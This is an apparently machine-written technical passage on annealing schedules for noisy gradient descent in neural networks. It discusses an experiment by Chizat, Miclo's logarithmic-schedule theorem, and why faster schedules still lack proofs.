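An experiment by Chizat also used a faster schedule than the theorem allows. The task was to approximate ten points on a torus with 50 particles. The temperature at iteration t was 20/(t + 1), and the noise stopped at iteration 800. Averaged over ten runs, annealing consistently reached a lower objective than noiseless descent, which got stuck in worse local minima. A logarithmic schedule with a = 20 would need about 10³⁴⁷ units of time to reach the same final temperature of 0.025.

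### Schedules that still lack a proof

The logarithmic schedule also has a classical proof for finite networks, at least in continuous time. Chizat cites a 1992 theorem by Miclo for a single particle in a suitable landscape. The theorem applies to a network if all the weights are treated as one particle and the penalised loss meets its conditions. The constant in the schedule then depends on the barriers of the whole loss. The theorem gives neither a useful training time nor an exponential rate.

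For the finite-width method of Tsipory and colleagues, the only proved schedule is a single switch-off. They name continuous annealing as future work, because their change-of-measure inequality compares the weights with a fixed Gibbs distribution, whereas a changing temperature makes that distribution move. Part of the argument does carry over. If β increases over time and the weight decay changes with it, the free energy E[L] + KL(pₜ‖p₀)/β still cannot rise, and a direct calculation gives

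KL(pₜ‖p₀) ≤ β(t) E[L(w₀)].

This is not enough to control the kernel, since the proof needs the stronger Rényi version to handle rare events. The Rényi version would also work only for a limited range of β, because the method requires a width of at least order βn. At any fixed width, β eventually becomes too large as the noise goes to zero, so a complete proof would have to switch to a local argument before that happens, as the switch-off theorem does.

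Schedules that halve the temperature in a reasonable time, such as τ = 1/t, have no general guarantee for networks that learn features. The counterexamples with non-interacting particles rule out a proof that uses only convexity and log-Sobolev inequalities, so a proof would have to show that the network's own landscape has no harmful barriers. Switching the noise off abruptly under mean-field scaling raises the same difficulty, because the switch-off theorem relies on a kernel condition that is not available at α = 1.
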